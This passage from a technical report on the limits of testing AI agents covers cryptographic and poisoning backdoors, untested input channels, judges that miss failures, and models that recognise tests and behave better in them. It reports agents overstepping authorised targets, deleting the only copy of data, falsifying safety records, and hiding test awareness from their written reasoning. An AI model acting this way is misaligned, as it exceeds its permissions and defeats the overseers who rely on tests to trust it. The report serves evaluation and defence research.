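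| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Neural networks, including language models | The obfuscated program | Secure obfuscation, which Choudhary and colleagues call impractical |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | Parameters | Finding a faint sparse pattern in noise is hard |

All of these results assume that the trainer is malicious and that certain mathematical problems are hard, which is widely believed but not proven. None of them deals with an agent that uses tools. They prove that such failures are possible but don't measure how common they are. Ordinary training is not designed to hide anything, so an accidental failure would need to acquire this kind of trigger by chance. The results are most relevant to someone who buys a model from an untrusted supplier, because no feasible amount of testing could rule out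 a backdoor.

Data poisoning, the usual way of planting backdoors in language models, offers the attacker less protection. The attacker adds training examples whose labels teach the model to respond to the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can learn the trigger rule from as many labeled examples as the attacker used. The attacker's training procedure learned the rule from labeled examples, so the defender can run the same procedure on a similar set. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

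In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was simple, and both failed when the trigger was a cryptographic puzzle. But the defender's examples must include some inputs that contain the trigger, so the proof doesn't help a tester who hasn't found one yet.

More test runs don't help find a backdoor with a cryptographic trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest instead that the customer supply the random numbers used in training and check that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm. They also consider adding noise to every input to disrupt the trigger, but a trainer who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to survive it.

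### Inputs the tests cannot produce

Testing can't find a failure, even one with a simple trigger, if the test environment can't produce that trigger. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of an Android app with a fault that appears only after a system event, such as a low battery. A fuzzer that cannot generate system events will never find the fault, so any estimate of the remaining risk applies only to that fuzzer, or to an attacker with a similar one.

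An agent's test environment may lack an input channel. Suppose that 1% of the office assistant's runs involve calendar invitations, but the test environment has no calendar. After 100,000 clean tests, the rule of three puts the failure rate for runs without invitations at no more than 0.003%. Every run with an invitation might still fail, so the upper limit for all runs is just over 1%, and no number of further tests of the same kind could bring it below 1%. Adding 300 clean tests with invitations would reduce the limit for those runs to about 1% and the overall limit to about 0.013%.

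A test environment without group chat would have missed OpenClaw's worst fault. Test environments may also lack memories built up over months, colleagues who change a file while the agent is using it, or runs of several hundred steps.

The discovery probability can fall almost to zero while an untested channel contains a failure that anyone could trigger, because it estimates only how often the current tests would show something new. To find such failures, testers need to list the channels and conditions of real use, compare them with the test environment, and add what is missing. More computation helps only after they have done this.

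### Failures that go unrecognized

A test may produce a failure that the judge doesn't notice. Böhme observes that a fuzzer's statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of failure that its checks can detect. A crash is easy to spot, but a program that gives a user too many privileges may appear to work normally.

Long agent runs make failures harder to recognize. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in each failed run, as marked by people. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. On science runs, which were much shorter and averaged ten steps, the best model found it in 63.2% of failed runs.

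A tester who knows that a run failed has discovered the failure, even if finding its cause takes another week. The table compares how well three of the judges notice that a run failed with how well they locate the mistake. The rates at which they flagged correct runs are calculated from the published precision, recall and numbers of runs.

| Judge | Software: located first mistake | Software: flagged failed runs | Software: flagged correct runs | Computer use: located first mistake | Computer use: flagged failed runs | Computer use: flagged correct runs |
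|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 82% | 55% | 32% | 98% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 71% | 48% | 30% | 97% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 32% | 17% | 25% | 92% | 51% |

The researchers conclude that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake. But their measure, the F1 score, overstates the judges' ability to detect failures. It combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so a judge can score well by flagging every run when most runs have failed, as most of the benchmark's computer-use runs had. Flagging every run would score 68% on software and 86% on computer use, while the best of the six judges scored 70% and 88%.

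Most of these failures were ordinary mistakes. A clear violation, such as a forbidden payment, may be easier to detect, but other failures are well hidden. In one run, an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of an experiment, and the benchmark scored the run as solved because the agent completed its task. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions across all their runs. Of these, 75% were irreversible, and a simple keyword search missed 77%.

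Sometimes the record of a failed run contains plain evidence that nobody uses. When Wang and colleagues found evidence in a failed run that contradicted the agents' mistaken belief, no agent had acted on it in 88% of cases. They also searched all 184 records of failed runs in their main source for signs of a crash. In 26 of the 58 records from one hand-built system, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software had then produced a final answer that no agent wrote. The people who labeled these records had mostly blamed a different agent.

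More runs can make up for a judge that misses failures at random. If the judge catches a third of them, the tester needs about three times as many runs. But a judge that only checks whether the task was completed will miss every harmful run that completes it, however many runs the tester does.

Using a larger judge is not a reliable remedy either. Judges disagree widely even about single replies to jailbreaks, and in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* the larger models were no better at finding mistakes. After training on labeled examples, a model with four billion parameters did better than all six. Testers can also check the environment directly, for example by comparing files before and after a run.

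### Agents that behave differently in tests

In the formula, *f* is the chance that the agent fails during a test. If the agent recognizes tests and behaves better in them, *f* will be lower than the chance that it fails in real use.

Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and measured how often each model gave a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. A model that can recognize a test when asked may still not consider the question unprompted.

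Testers often look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, but these remarks can be misleading. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
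| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A tester who read only the reasoning would have thought the newer model was less aware of tests. The trend does not hold for every model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether a tester could detect from a model's internal activity that it had recognized a test without saying so. They trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognized a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. Three kinds of interpretability method, built without knowledge of what the symbol meant, could not reliably predict when it would appear. The model used the symbol mostly on exam-style questions and almost never in agent tasks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about agents.

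The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The dangers may have been more obvious in the runs where it suspected a test, which would also make the model more careful. In one run, the model noted that it was in a simulation and carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

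Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing internal signals of this awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse but had a limited effect on deception and power-seeking. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had small effects at most.

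A model may also behave well because it expects someone to check its work, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examines this kind of reasoning. In one scenario, where a model could falsify safety records, the share of runs with such reasoning fell from 54.9% in an intermediate version of the model to 2.7% in the released one, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the released model behaved well for the right reasons or still expected to be checked and had stopped writing that down.

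An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean test record. Suppose the office assistant suspects a test in 99% of test runs but never in real use, and never breaks a rule when it suspects one. Of 3,000 clean tests, only about 30 are then evidence about real use. The upper limit on the failure rate in deployment is about 10%, instead of the 0.1% that the rule of three would give for 3,000 runs. The tester could bring the limit back to about 0.1% by running 100 times as many tests, but no number of tests would help if the assistant suspected a test every time.

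*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. An agent may find a request to shut down a power station suspicious wherever it receives it, so a test with the same mix of tasks as real use would still be representative. A mailbox full of invented names is a clue that exists only in the test, and testers need to remove such differences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that testers also limit their claims to the conditions in which they observed the behavior.

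### Hidden failures that were easy to find

The problem may usually be less severe than these five causes suggest. If the interaction rule holds for agents, most failures will need only a few conditions to occur, and many will leave partial signals that a search can follow.

Some failures occur often under the right test but are hard to find because someone has to think of that test first. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorized to do. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, so a tester using this test would need about two runs to see the failure.

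GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its target in the same test. This is good evidence of improvement on that kind of task, but we would also expect this result if Astra recognized the test. OpenAI later added a note that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Planted backdoors can be easy to detect too, when the attacker uses ordinary methods. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied 40 poisoned models that write by filling in hidden words. Its detector looks for words with an unusually strong influence on the answer. It caught 99.3% of the backdoors on average, with a 5% false-alarm rate. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a method that uses the model's internals detected triggered inputs almost perfectly, even on a model trained to conceal the backdoor from other detectors. Such a method could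 stop an attack in deployment even if nobody had found the trigger beforehand.

Developers can inspect the model's internals, return a simulated environment to a saved state, and search the logs of real use, while an outside attacker can usually only send inputs and read replies. Tests based on those logs can also resemble real use more closely than invented scenarios do. But the attacker has the easier goal, because they need to find only one failure.

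### What more computation can fix

The table summarizes the effect of running many more tests of the same kind.

| Cause | Effect of more tests | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | The chance of discovery rises steadily | Better sampling, deployment logs |
| Trigger with no partial signal | Useless if the trigger is cryptographic | Control over training, detection during use |
| Input outside the tests' reach | None | Adding the missing channel or condition |
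| Unrecognized failure | Helps only if the judge sometimes catches that kind of failure | Checks on the environment, better-trained judges |
| Different behavior in tests | Helps only if the agent sometimes fails to recognize a test | More realistic tests, monitoring of real use |

Some failures will probably remain after all of this. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered security flaws in software is effectively unlimited. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behavioral property. This is weaker evidence about any single agent, because a tester may still be able to settle the question for one program.

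Spring advises putting more effort into quick repairs and resilient systems, which makes sense even if the number of flaws is finite. For the office assistant, this might mean keeping backups that the assistant cannot delete and holding any email with a payroll file until a person approves it. Both measures limit the damage from failures that no test has found.
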